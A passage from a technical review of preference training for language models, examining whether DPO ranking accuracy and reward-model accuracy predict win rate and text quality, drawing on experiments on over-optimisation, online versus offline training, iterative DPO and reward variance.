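Accuracy on fixed pairs violates prevalence-consistency because it weights each pair by its frequency in the dataset, not by how often the model writes those responses. Also, when two models are mixed, the mixture's accuracy can differ from the average of their accuracies. Suppose A is preferred to B, and model 1 gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, while model 2 gives them 0.1 and 0.5. Policy ranking accuracy on this pair is 100% for model 1 and 0% for model 2. A model that acts like each of them half the time gives A 0.30 and B 0.45, so its accuracy is 0%, but prevalence-consistency requires the average, 50%.

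The theorem depends on its conditions, including that responses are averaged in proportion to their frequency. This average ignores variety and gives no extra weight to rare but disastrous responses. A developer of a medical chatbot might reasonably weigh those responses more heavily. The theorem also leaves $h$ and the opponent open, and different choices can rank two models differently. It still establishes that a measure that ignores how often the model writes a response cannot faithfully summarize preferences about the model's writing.

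### Lower DPO loss with a lower win rate

Zhang and Ranganath apply the same reasoning to the DPO loss. The loss has the right optimum, but before training reaches it, a lower loss need not mean a higher win rate. One reason is that the pairs are fixed, as in the example where the policy drifted to C. They show that the problem remains even if every pair consists of a fresh response from the policy and one from the reference model, and the preference probabilities are exact.

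In the paper's example, raters prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, and the untrained reference model gives the three responses probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. One policy gives them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.8, 0.001 and 0.199. The paper reports that the first policy has the lower loss, 0.51 against 0.78, but also the lower win rate, 54% against 67%. Recalculating from those probabilities with $\beta = 1$ gives losses of 0.69 and 0.86 and win rates of 51% and 78%, so the first policy still has the lower loss, and its win rate is even further behind. In both calculations, the second policy has a higher loss than the reference model, yet raters usually prefer its responses to that model's. Its loss is high because it almost never writes B, which raters only slightly prefer to C, and its win rate is high because it usually writes A.

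The implicit reward ranks two of the three pairs correctly for each policy. So two policies can have the same ranking accuracy over all possible pairs and still have win rates 27 points apart.

To show that this was not a rare coincidence, Zhang and Ranganath plotted win rate against loss for 5,000 random policies in this setting, keeping only those with a lower loss than the reference model. The points form a broad cloud instead of a falling line, so in some pairs of policies, the one with the lower loss also has the lower win rate. They found such pairs for other starting probabilities and preference strengths too. However, the plot shows possible policies without the order in which real training visits them, so it cannot show how often DPO gets worse as its loss falls.

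Zhang and Ranganath also trained Pythia 2.8B on two dialogue datasets, using one judge model both to relabel the training pairs and to score the results, so the labels matched the evaluation exactly. On one dataset, DPO roughly reached the theoretical win rate of its optimum when $\beta$ was large, but fell short when $\beta$ was small. RLHF fell short by more, even though its objective is a form of win rate. Replacing its learned reward with the judge lowered the win rate in all eight combinations of dataset and $\beta$. They attribute the shortfall to the difficulty of optimisation. The variant with the judge also compared each response with a single random opponent, which probably made its training signal noisier.

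### Accuracy as a diagnostic

One could reply that ranking accuracy is useful as an easy-to-compute diagnostic, and that nobody, including Chen and colleagues, proposed it as a definition of good writing. It requires only the probabilities of existing text, whereas a win rate requires new responses and a judge for each comparison.

The reply is fair, and Zhang and Ranganath's theorem does not refute it. A measure can fail both of their conditions and still predict win rate well. Whether accuracy does so is an empirical question, and Chen and colleagues found that the relationship between accuracy and win rate depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference model. This fits the examples here, in which accuracy became uninformative because most of the probability had moved to responses outside the pair.

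Developers can easily watch for this by tracking the log-probability of preferred responses alongside accuracy. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) similarly notes that a growing margin does not guarantee healthy response probabilities. But a fall in this log-probability does not by itself show whether the model writes worse. A's probability fell from 0.45 to 0.20 in the example with a 20% win rate, and to 0.02 in the one with a 92% win rate. Only sampling from the model shows which responses gained probability. In the refusal experiment, reading a few dozen responses would have exposed a failure that was not visible in the falling loss.

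## What experiments show about ranking accuracy and the quality of text

Ranking accuracy would be a useful diagnostic if it rose and fell with win rate, even if no theorem guaranteed this. Several groups have tested the relationship by measuring both in the same models. The two measures rise together early in DPO training but soon stop doing so, and some of the models that produce the best text rank fixed pairs no better than chance.

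### Accuracy and win rate during one training run

Chen and colleagues tracked Pythia 2.8B through DPO training on Anthropic's dialogues, up to the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. They measured policy ranking accuracy on the training data. To measure win rate, they had GPT-4 compare 500 of the model's responses to training prompts with the reference model's responses.

Ranking accuracy and win rate both rose at first, but then accuracy kept rising while win rate fell. The loss was still falling on both training and test pairs, so this was not ordinary overfitting. A developer who tracked only the loss or the accuracy would have trained past the peak in win rate without noticing.

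Accuracy rose only slightly. By that checkpoint, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs, so a model that started out ranking about 47% of pairs correctly could have gained at most about 5 percentage points.

The distance the model's weights had moved from their starting values best predicted whether ranking accuracy and win rate moved together. Chen and colleagues suspect that pushing the reward margin too far damages abilities the model acquired in pretraining. The win rate could also have fallen because probability shifted to poor responses outside the training pairs, and the experiment does not show which explanation is correct.

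### Changing the weight of the reference model

A second experiment varied how strongly the reference model influences the loss. Chen and colleagues multiplied the reference model's term by a number $\gamma$:

$$\ell_\gamma = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta - \gamma\,\Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Ordinary DPO has $\gamma = 1$. Setting $\gamma = 0$ removes the reference model from the loss, and training then aims directly at policy ranking accuracy. The researchers trained Pythia 2.8B with nine values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 2 and compared the best model from each.

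The value of $\gamma$ changes how much weight each pair has in the first training step. With $\beta = 0.1$, a pair that the reference model ranks wrongly by 10 in log-probability has a weight of 0.73 when $\gamma = 0$, 0.50 when $\gamma = 1$ and 0.27 when $\gamma = 2$. For a pair that it ranks correctly by the same amount, the weights are 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73. A small $\gamma$ therefore concentrates training on the reference model's mistakes, while a large one mostly strengthens preferences that the model already has.

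Accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction only when $\gamma$ was 1.25 or higher, and ordinary DPO falls just below that range. This result agrees with the earlier finding in *FocalPO* that emphasising misranked pairs produced worse text than emphasising correctly ranked ones. But the result is based on few models, since only four of the nine $\gamma$ values are 1.25 or higher.

### DPO with different penalties and model sizes

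Both of these experiments used policy ranking accuracy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) instead tested implicit reward accuracy on held-out data. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$ for each combination of model size and loss. The three losses were DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC's loss on a pair stops falling once the reward margin reaches a set size. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

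For DPO and SLiC, implicit reward accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models both fitted the preference data better and wrote better summaries. Rafailov and colleagues found no discernible relationship among IPO models of the same size. Training loss predicted win rate no better than implicit reward accuracy did.

Ranking accuracy could therefore help someone choose between a small and a large model, but that choice is usually obvious without it. Accuracy did not help with the choices developers face more often, such as which $\beta$ to use or when to stop training.

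Distance from the reference model was much more informative. Win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, a pattern known as over-optimisation. With a weak KL penalty, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models reached their best win rate within the first quarter of a single pass through the data, then got worse. The smallest models deteriorated soonest. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a curve with two fitted constants described the results well:

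$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. If $a$ is three times $b$, performance peaks at a KL divergence of about 55, and the entire gain is lost by about 400. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) had studied the same pattern in models optimised against an explicit reward model. The pattern also appears under DPO, which suggests that removing the separate reward model does not remove the problem. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the exact formula matters less than the shape.

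Likelihood displacement followed the same pattern. On held-out pairs, win rate first improved as the implicit reward of the preferred responses fell, then declined once that reward had fallen further.

### Offline and online training with the same loss

The largest separation between ranking and writing comes from a comparison of training on fixed pairs with training on fresh ones. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used IPO for both, so that the loss could not explain the difference. In the notation used earlier, IPO's squared loss on a pair is

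$$\ell_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(\Delta - \Delta_{\text{ref}} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

The paper's main formula gives the target as $\beta/2$, but its appendix and its description of $\beta$ imply the version used here. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is zero when training has shifted the difference in log-probability by exactly 5 in favour of the preferred response. Shifts of 3 and 7 give the same loss, whereas DPO's loss would be lower for 7.

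The offline runs trained on a fixed dataset. In the online runs, the current policy generated two new responses to each prompt, a preference model picked the better one, and the policy took a training step on that pair. The four tasks used OpenAI's summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues, and conversations from Chatbot Arena.

To judge the results consistently, Tang and colleagues adapted a simulated set-up from Gao and colleagues, in which a model replaces human raters. They trained a preference model with 11 billion parameters on the original labels, treated its choices as the truth, and used this gold-standard judge to relabel all the training pairs. They trained the offline policies directly on the new labels and guided the online runs with a smaller preference model trained on the same labels. The smaller preference model and the policies each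 had 770 million parameters. They then used the gold-standard judge to measure win rates on 2,048 prompts against a strong fixed opponent, which had been trained online with that judge's labels.

Both methods started from the same relabelled pairs, so neither had extra information about preferences. Online training still reached a higher peak win rate on all four tasks and generally did better at the same KL divergence. The gap was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two tasks.

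The implicit rewards of the offline policies ranked the fixed pairs more accurately than those of the online policies, even though the offline policies generated worse text. Accuracy rose from chance to between 60% and 70% for the offline policies and stayed at or slightly below 50% for the online policies.

The online policies may have learned something about quality even though their accuracy was near 50%. Online training teaches the policy to rank the responses it currently generates, not the fixed pairs, and as soon as the policy makes progress on one kind of response, it starts generating another. Tang and colleagues suggest that under these conditions a model of limited capacity may never rank any particular set of responses well, even as it moves probability towards better ones.

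The negative relationship between ranking accuracy and text quality appears when online and offline policies are pooled. It reflects what each method trains, so it does not show that better ranking makes a model write worse. Within the offline runs, Tang and colleagues found little correlation between the two. They infer that raising a policy's accuracy on the preference data, such as by changing the loss or the architecture, is unlikely to improve its text much.

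The small preference model ranked responses more accurately than any of the policies. It reached 70 to 90% accuracy in training, while the offline policies peaked at about 70%. It also remained more accurate on responses from the online run, although its accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the original data. These results don't cleanly compare implicit and explicit rewards, because the preference model takes both responses as input together, whereas an ordinary reward model scores each one separately.

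### How well a policy ranks its own responses

Accuracy on fixed pairs could be uninformative because the policy no longer generates responses like those in the pairs. An alternative is to sample two responses from the policy, have a judge choose the better one, and check whether the policy's implicit reward is higher for that response.

In the three-response examples of the previous section, this measure distinguishes the good policy from the bad one. The implicit reward correctly ranks about 2% of pairs of different responses drawn from the policy with the 20% win rate, and about 99% of those drawn from the policy with the 92% win rate.

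A policy at the exact optimum of its training objective should get every such pair right, as long as the judge's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Tang and colleagues found that none of their policies, even the online ones, did statistically significantly better than chance at any stage of training. A single model made all the judgements and always picked the response it scored higher, so disagreement between raters cannot be the reason.

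The test may have been too small to detect a weak ability to rank, though. For a related measurement, on responses collected during an online run, the researchers used 64 pairs for each checkpoint. If they used a similar number here, accuracy would have had to reach about 62% to be clearly distinguishable from chance. Two responses from one policy are also likely to be closer in quality than a typical pair in a dataset, which makes them harder to rank.

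A short calculation shows why this measure is connected to writing. Consider the family of policies

$$\pi_s(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{s\,\hat r(x,y)}$$

With $s = 0$ this is the reference model, and with $s = 1/\beta$ it is the trained policy. A larger $s$ exaggerates whatever training has changed. If $q$ is the quality of a response, the average quality changes with $s$ at the rate

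$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}[q] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_s}(\hat r, q)$$

The covariance is taken over the policy's own responses. If it is positive, moving the policy further in the same direction would improve the text, and if it is negative, training has overshot and moving back towards the reference model would help. A policy that ranks its own responses at chance probably has a covariance near zero, so it has little to gain from moving further in the same direction. It can still improve if it learns a different implicit reward from new labels, which online training provides at every step.

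Tang and colleagues give a related reason why online IPO does not raise this accuracy. Each step adjusts the probabilities of the two sampled responses to improve how the policy ranks them, but the loss does not account for how the step changes which responses the policy will sample next.

The implicit reward may partly measure length when it scores a policy's own text. Rafailov and colleagues sampled summaries from their trained models and tested how well a linear function of summary length explained the implicit reward. Length explained much more of the variation for the 1-billion-parameter models than for the larger ones, and more when the KL penalty kept the policy close to the reference model. They suggest that a model with limited capacity, or one kept close to the reference model, relies on the simplest feature of the data. Correcting for length during training did not prevent over-optimisation,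 so other features must contribute too.

### Which data improve offline training

If the offline policies wrote worse because their data were poor, better data should close the gap. Tang and colleagues tested several replacements, using responses that the online policy had written after 800 or 4,000 training steps:

| Training pairs for the offline policy | What the data add | Effect on the policy's text |
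|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | Similar to two responses from the starting model | Hard to beat |
| Starting model and online policy at 800 steps | More contrast, with one response still familiar | Similar to the original pairs, varying by task |
| Online policy at 800 and at 4,000 steps | Contrast and higher quality | Worse than when one response came from the starting model |
| Two responses from the online policy at 4,000 steps | The highest quality | Only slightly better than the starting model |
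| Everything from the online run, in random order | The same coverage as online training | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |

The original pairs resemble samples from the starting model because the researchers had fine-tuned that model on both responses in every pair. Having at least one response that the starting model could plausibly have generated helped most. Neither high quality alone nor a large difference between the two responses helped.

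The theory of IPO predicts that the optimal policy will improve on the model that generated the data, so training on a strong model's responses should produce an even stronger model. With the high-quality pairs, the policy instead performed far worse than the model that generated them. The prediction assumes that the data give every possible response some probability, and Tang and colleagues suspect that it failed because the data did not meet this assumption. A policy can also achieve a low loss by ranking two excellent responses correctly while giving both far too little probability to ever generate them.

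*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) puts more weight on response quality, arguing that DPO provides no explicit signal to make a high-quality response more likely if nothing like it appears in the data. The two findings are compatible if good responses are necessary for large improvements but not sufficient. The experiments show that adding excellent responses to a dataset can be wasted effort if the starting model would almost never produce them.

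The shuffled-data test isolates the effect of timing. Training the offline policy on the online run's pairs in their original order reproduced the online result, because every training step was the same. Light shuffling did not lower the win rate, but heavy shuffling did, even though the pairs were the same. The policy therefore seems to learn most from a comparison while it is still likely to generate similar responses.

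How much the order of the training data matters depends on the loss. Tang and colleagues also trained policies to imitate the better response in each pair, without pushing down the other. With this loss, shuffled data from the online run worked about as well as online training. Imitation raises the probability of good responses whatever the policy's current state, so the order should matter less. The result suggests that part of the offline policies' difficulty comes from learning to rank, and not only from old data.

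### Tests on larger models

When Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters, the gap between offline and online training narrowed but did not close. On two of the three tasks they tested at these sizes, offline training on shuffled online data caught up considerably with online training. Offline training on the original pairs caught up more slowly, and the researchers could not tell whether the remaining gap would eventually disappear. They did not retest how accuracy relates to win rate with these larger policies.

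Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained larger models, the 7- and 35-billion-parameter versions of Cohere's Command R. They used DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, with six settings for each. The two datasets were UltraFeedback and a collection of more than 100,000 pairs covering chat, code, safety and other tasks.

They measured the average log-probability per token of the preferred and rejected responses in validation pairs, without subtracting the reference model's. The difference between the two averages is closely related to length-normalised policy ranking accuracy, but it measures the size of the gap rather than the share of pairs ranked correctly. To assess the text, they used a reward model to score each policy's answers to 433 prompts, along with answers from competitors such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and converted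 the difference in scores into a probability of winning with a sigmoid.

Wider gaps between the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses did not reliably produce better text. With DPO and IPO, the runs with very wide gaps often got worse after about 1,000 steps. The models that combined the highest probability for preferred responses with the lowest for rejected ones were not the best. For both model sizes, a curve described the relationship between the likelihood of preferred responses and the probability of winning about 25% more accurately than a straight line. The 35-billion-parameter model thus showed the same broad pattern of improvement followed by decline.

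Shi and colleagues attribute the pattern to variety. Models that gave preferred responses a very high likelihood remembered facts better, but slightly lower likelihoods went with more varied output and better answers to new prompts. Beyond some point, more variety became harmful. They propose two warning signs that a developer can compute without a judge, both based on the ten most likely tokens at each position:

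- The entropy among those tokens, which measures how evenly they share probability, starts to fall after having risen. This suggests that other tokens have overtaken the ones in the preferred response.
- Their combined probability shrinks, so the model more often picks an unlikely token. The text becomes more random and may even switch language partway through.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) also considered the size of the reward margins. It compared variants of DPO on Llama 3.2 3B, using differences between UltraFeedback's scores as a measure of preference strength. One variant had lower implicit reward accuracy than another, but its reward margins followed the score differences more closely, and it obtained the highest overall score in the paper's evaluation. The more accurate variant had gained its advantage in accuracy largely on pairs whose two responses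 were nearly equal in quality, where a correct ranking matters least.

### How strong the evidence is

The main tests differ in almost every respect:

| Study | What it measures | Pairs | Judge of the text | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Policy ranking accuracy | Training pairs from Anthropic's dialogues | GPT-4 | 2.8 billion |
| Rafailov and colleagues | Implicit reward accuracy | Held-out Reddit summaries | GPT-4 Turbo | 6.9 billion |
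| Tang and colleagues | Implicit reward accuracy | Training pairs from four tasks, relabelled | Simulated gold standard | 0.77 billion |
| Shi and colleagues | Size of the gap in likelihood | Validation pairs from two datasets | Reward model | 35 billion |

Together, these varied studies overcome several objections that would be serious against any one of them. Rafailov and colleagues found no useful correlation between accuracy on held-out pairs and text quality, so memorisation of training pairs alone is unlikely to explain why accuracy fails to predict the quality of new text. They also found no useful correlation for DPO itself, so the result of Tang and colleagues is unlikely to be peculiar to IPO. If anything, the link should have been easier to find with IPO, because Rafailov and colleagues observed less over-optimisation with IPO than with DPO.

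A more lasting concern is that models, rather than people, judged the text in all of these comparisons. GPT-4 may judge by different criteria from the raters who labelled the pairs, which could hide a real link between ranking accuracy and text quality. Tang and colleagues avoided this mismatch by using one model as a simulated judge, both to define the correct ranking of every pair and to judge every response. Accuracy still did not predict win rate. It is still uncertain whether people would prefer the same policies as this judge.

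The effect of model size on the link between accuracy and win rate is less clear, because the studies that measured accuracy stopped at 6.9 billion parameters, far below the largest models developers now train. Rafailov and colleagues found less over-optimisation in their largest models, which could mean that accuracy and win rate remain linked for longer as models grow. The results for Command R show that a model with 35 billion parameters can still get worse as its likelihood gap widens. But this is only indirect evidence about accuracy, because the gap can widen while accuracy stays the same.

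Measurement noise could also make a real correlation look weaker. An accuracy of 65% estimated from 256 pairs has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If the true accuracies of a group of models also had a standard deviation of 3 points, a true correlation of 0.8 with win rate would appear as roughly 0.57, even without noise in the win rates. The actual reduction is probably smaller, because all the models were tested on the same prompts and some of the errors cancel when models are compared. Noise is a poor explanation for a win rate that rises and then steadily falls while accuracy climbs.

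The correlation between ranking accuracy and win rate depends on which models are compared. It is positive across the early checkpoints of a single DPO run and negative across the later ones. It can be positive across models of different sizes, because larger models do better at both ranking and generation. It is close to zero across runs that differ only in $\beta$, and negative between online and offline training. A single correlation would mix these cases, and its sign would depend on how many models of each kind the sample contained.

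### When accuracy is a usable guide

Ranking accuracy is most reliably linked to text quality when the policy has moved only a short distance from its reference model. The policy still writes similar text at that point, so if the preference pairs resemble that text, ranking them better usually goes with better responses. This also helps explain why the original pairs worked so well for offline training, since they were close to what the starting model wrote. Weakening the KL penalty or training for longer moves the policy to where the pairs are no longer informative.

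Tracking the KL divergence can help a developer notice when the policy is leaving this region. The developer still needs to evaluate the generated text, because online and offline policies with the same KL divergence had different win rates. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate rather than loss.

Papers still report accuracy as evidence that preference training has worked, as Bu and colleagues do for their model that plans TikTok advertisements. Their figures from before and after DPO use different measures. Even if the measures were the same, a gain of about 7 percentage points would show only that the model had learned something about which existing plans attract more clicks. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, offline policies improved more than this in accuracy but still produced worse text than online policies whose accuracy had not improved.

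## Whether a more accurate reward trains a better model

So far, accuracy has described how well a trained policy ranks existing pairs. A reward can also be used to score responses that a policy then learns from. Errors in those scores directly affect training, whereas a policy may never write anything like the fixed pairs it misranks. The accuracy of the reward used for scoring could therefore predict the quality of the text, even though the policy's own accuracy does not. Experiments support this in some settings, and the link is strongest when training uses only the order of the scores and when the pairs used to measure accuracy resemble the responses that the reward will score.

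### Iterative DPO with two labellers

Iterative DPO repeats DPO on fresh responses from the policy, with a reward in place of human raters. Lin and colleagues used this version:

1. Train a policy with DPO on an existing preference dataset.
2. Choose a labeller, either an explicit reward model trained on the same dataset or the implicit reward of the policy from step 1.
3. Sample eight responses from the current policy to each prompt in a new set.
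4. Score all eight with the labeller.
5. Pair the highest-scoring response, as the preferred one, with the lowest-scoring response, as the rejected one.
6. Run DPO on the new pairs, then return to step 3 with the new policy.

The labeller stays the same throughout, so it has to score answers to unfamiliar prompts from a policy that keeps changing. Lin and colleagues ran two rounds with Gemma 2B, using UltraFeedback for the first two steps, and measured length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval:

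| Labeller | Before DPO | After the first DPO stage | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 5.9% | 10.1% | 13.6% | 13.9% |
| Implicit reward | 5.9% | 10.1% | 11.0% | 11.1% |

The explicit reward's labels added 3.8 percentage points to the first DPO stage, and the implicit reward's labels added 1.0. For this model and dataset, the explicit reward was also about 3 points more accurate on held-out pairs, so the more accurate reward trained the better model.

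The evidence is only suggestive. With 805 instructions, each win rate has a standard error of up to about 1.2 points, and the published results do not show how much the win rates would vary between runs. Two labellers are also too few to show that the gap was caused by accuracy rather than some other difference between them.

### Labelling with the model's own implicit reward

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, obtained much larger gains from an implicit labeller. They started from two models that had already gone through DPO on UltraFeedback, Zephyr 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B. In each round, the model wrote 16 responses per prompt and its own implicit reward picked the best and the worst. The researchers mixed these pairs with some of the original ones and ran DPO again, with the current policy as the new reference model. After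 two rounds, the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

| Training after the first DPO stage | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7% | 18.2% |
| More DPO on the original pairs | 5.0% | 21.0% |
| New pairs, with the model prompted to act as judge | 14.1% | 21.8% |
| New pairs, labelled by the implicit reward | 20.7% | 27.6% |

Much of this gain depended on a correction for length. Under the uncorrected implicit reward, winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than losers. Chen, Liu and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each character, set so that winners and losers had about the same average length. In a one-round test on Zephyr without any of the original pairs, the penalty raised the length-controlled win rate from 13.3% to 18.9%. Zephyr started at 12.7%, so the uncorrected labels had added only 0.6 points on this measure, although they raised the ordinary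 win rate from 10.7% to 15.4%. Lin and colleagues describe no such correction, which may be one reason their implicit labeller helped so little.

It may seem odd that a model can improve by learning from its own judgements. Suppose the new labels follow the implicit reward exactly, with Bradley-Terry probabilities, and DPO reaches its optimum with the same $\beta$. The new policy is then

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta} = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

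If the first stage doubled the probability of one response relative to another, the new round doubles it again. In this ideal case, a round of self-labelling has the same effect as keeping the same reward and halving $\beta$. It adds no information about what people like, but it can still help if the first stage moved in a good direction and stopped too early. It also exaggerates any bias in the reward, including a bias towards length. The length penalty and the original pairs do add outside information. Chen, Liu and colleagues saw no further improvement after three rounds, as expected if the model was mostly repeating an earlier change.

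They also compared labellers on 500 pairs of Zephyr's own responses. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of them, compared with 62.4% for an explicit reward model built from the same starting model and preference data. Another explicit reward model, trained on 555,000 pairs, agreed on 65.6%. The implicit reward's advantage over the first explicit model appears to conflict with the findings of Lin and colleagues, who used the same starting model and dataset and found the two types about equally accurate on ordinary held-out pairs.

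The test pairs probably favoured the implicit reward, because they came from the first round's training set, for which it had selected the best and worst of 16 responses. A reward is usually more reliable on pairs that it separates widely, and the explicit reward models were not tested on pairs they had selected themselves. Chen, Liu and colleagues also did not train a policy on pairs chosen by the explicit reward models. Their experiments show that an implicit reward can be a useful labeller, but not that it labels better than an explicit reward model.

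### Implicit rewards for partial responses

Reinforcement learning can apply an implicit reward to individual tokens, crediting each with its own log-ratio. Ranking accuracy on complete responses can then fail to reveal a serious fault. Gao and colleagues point out that ordinary training constrains only the total reward, so a correct solution with a total of 1 might get 2 for its first step and −1 for its second. Complete solutions would still rank correctly, but reinforcement learning would discourage the second step even if it was sound.

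Their alternative, which trains the reward to predict eventual success from each partial solution, shows how much this can matter. With Qwen3 8B, the two kinds of implicit reward were equally good at choosing among complete answers to mathematics problems:

| Measure, with Qwen3 8B | DPO-trained reward | Reward trained on partial solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the answer chosen from several | 46.7% | 46.8% |
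| F1 score for locating errors | 42.4 | 45.6 |
| Accuracy of the policy it helped to train | 34.3% | 36.3% |

Both policies also learned from a program that checked the final answer. Training with that program alone gave an accuracy of 33.5%, so the DPO-trained reward added 0.8 percentage points and the other reward added 2.8. Some sign of this difference appeared in the test on individual steps but not in the test on complete answers.

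Scores on the two tests can move in opposite directions. When Gao and colleagues gave more weight to the later parts of solutions, Qwen3 0.6B's reward became better at choosing between complete answers and worse at locating errors. Giving more weight to the earlier parts had the opposite effect. A developer therefore needs to test a reward on the task it will perform in training.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 human votes

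Explicit reward models can be used to test more broadly whether the weak link between accuracy and text quality is peculiar to DPO's implicit reward. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used nine of them to rank responses from the same policy, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the researchers paired its top-ranked response to each prompt with one from a random position in its ranking, then ran DPO separately on each of the nine datasets. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the resulting models blind, casting 12,190 votes over six days.

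The best labeller, Athene-RM-70B, produced a model with an Arena score of 1216, and the worst, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, produced one with 1172. On the usual Arena scale, the first model would win about 56% of votes against the second. The untrained policy scored 1178, and four of the nine labellers produced no improvement on it, including Nemotron, by far the largest reward model in the test.

Frick and colleagues then looked for measurements that would have predicted these scores. Accuracy on 16,038 earlier Chatbot Arena votes predicted them best, with a correlation of 0.77. Taking a low score across prompt categories, instead of the average, raised the correlation to 0.80, which suggests that a labeller's weak areas matter more than its strong ones. Metrics that used the reward models to rank whole chatbots had almost no predictive value. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the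 outcome among these strong reward models.

This is the best evidence that a reward's accuracy can predict how well it trains a model, partly because people judged the results. But the conditions were favourable, because the test pairs, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena. The accuracy therefore measured agreement with much the same population that judged the models.

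The correlation is also uncertain because it comes from only nine models. With nine independent points, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues found it by comparing many metrics on the same nine models, which tends to overstate the best metric's correlation. A single model can also change the result substantially. In their separate test on verifiable questions, the correlation between accuracy and the Arena results, calculated from the published scores, drops from about 0.60 to about 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B.

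### How much a noisy reward can teach

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used a simulation to avoid the cost of human votes. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, each on data with a different share of its labels flipped. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they measured how much of the possible improvement in the true reward a policy achieved when trained on the substitute. If training on the true reward would raise it by 10 points and training on the substitute raises it by 6, the result is 0.6.

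They used best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged and picks the highest-scoring of $n$ responses, and PPO, which trains the policy, here without a KL penalty. Accuracy on RewardBench correlated with the result at 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO. Accuracy therefore accounted for 57% of the variation in the best-of-n results and 41% in the PPO results, and reward models of similar accuracy often produced quite different policies.

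To see what accuracy should predict, suppose a reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Each extra point of measured reward then brings, on average, $d$ points of true reward, where $d$ is the true reward's share of the total variance. Wen and colleagues calculate the relation between $d$ and accuracy numerically, but it also has a simple form:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{d}}{180^\circ}$$

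An accuracy of 65% corresponds to a $d$ of 0.21, and 75% to 0.50. A policy that appears to gain 10 points would really gain about 2 at 65% accuracy and 5 at 75%.

This kind of noise does less harm when each pair consists of the best and worst responses in a group. Under the same assumptions, a labeller that ranks 65% of random pairs correctly would be right about 84% of the time when it pairs the best of eight responses with the worst, and one with 75% accuracy would be right about 96% of the time.

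Selection can concentrate systematic errors instead of averaging them out. If a reward favours length, the highest-scoring of eight responses is likely to be one of the longest. Models trained by two equally accurate labellers can therefore learn very different behaviour. Wen and colleagues saw something similar in their best-of-n results. When they treated one reward as the truth, the true score hardly fell as selection became stronger, but with another it clearly declined, even when the rewards used for selection were similarly accurate.

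The choice of test pairs also affected how well accuracy predicted the outcome. For PPO, the most useful pairs contrasted very good responses with average ones, probably because PPO moves the policy towards text where those distinctions matter. For best-of-n, pairs of average and poor responses were more informative. Using responses from the policy itself did not consistently help. Rewriting the test prompts weakened the link for PPO, and testing several responses per prompt usually strengthened it.

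### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Reinforcement learning depends on how far apart the scores are, which accuracy does not measure. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study reward variance, the variance of a reward's scores over responses sampled from the policy. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such responses. If the scores are nearly equal, the policy gets little indication of how to change.

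For example, suppose a policy writes three responses with equal probability, and their true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. One teacher ranks all three correctly but barely separates them, and another gets the last two the wrong way round:

| | Response A | Response B | Response C | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | – | – |
| Accurate teacher | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 3 of 3 | 0.00007 |
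| Less accurate teacher | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 0.17 |

A policy gradient step raises a response's score before the softmax in proportion to the response's probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. With a step size of 1, the average true reward rises from 0.500 to 0.501 with the accurate teacher and to 0.530 with the less accurate one.

Multiplying the accurate teacher's scores by 50 would solve the problem in this example. Razin, Wang and colleagues therefore put all rewards on the same scale before comparing them. A reward can still have low variance after this step if it uses most of its range to separate fluent text from kinds of response that the policy seldom writes, such as gibberish.

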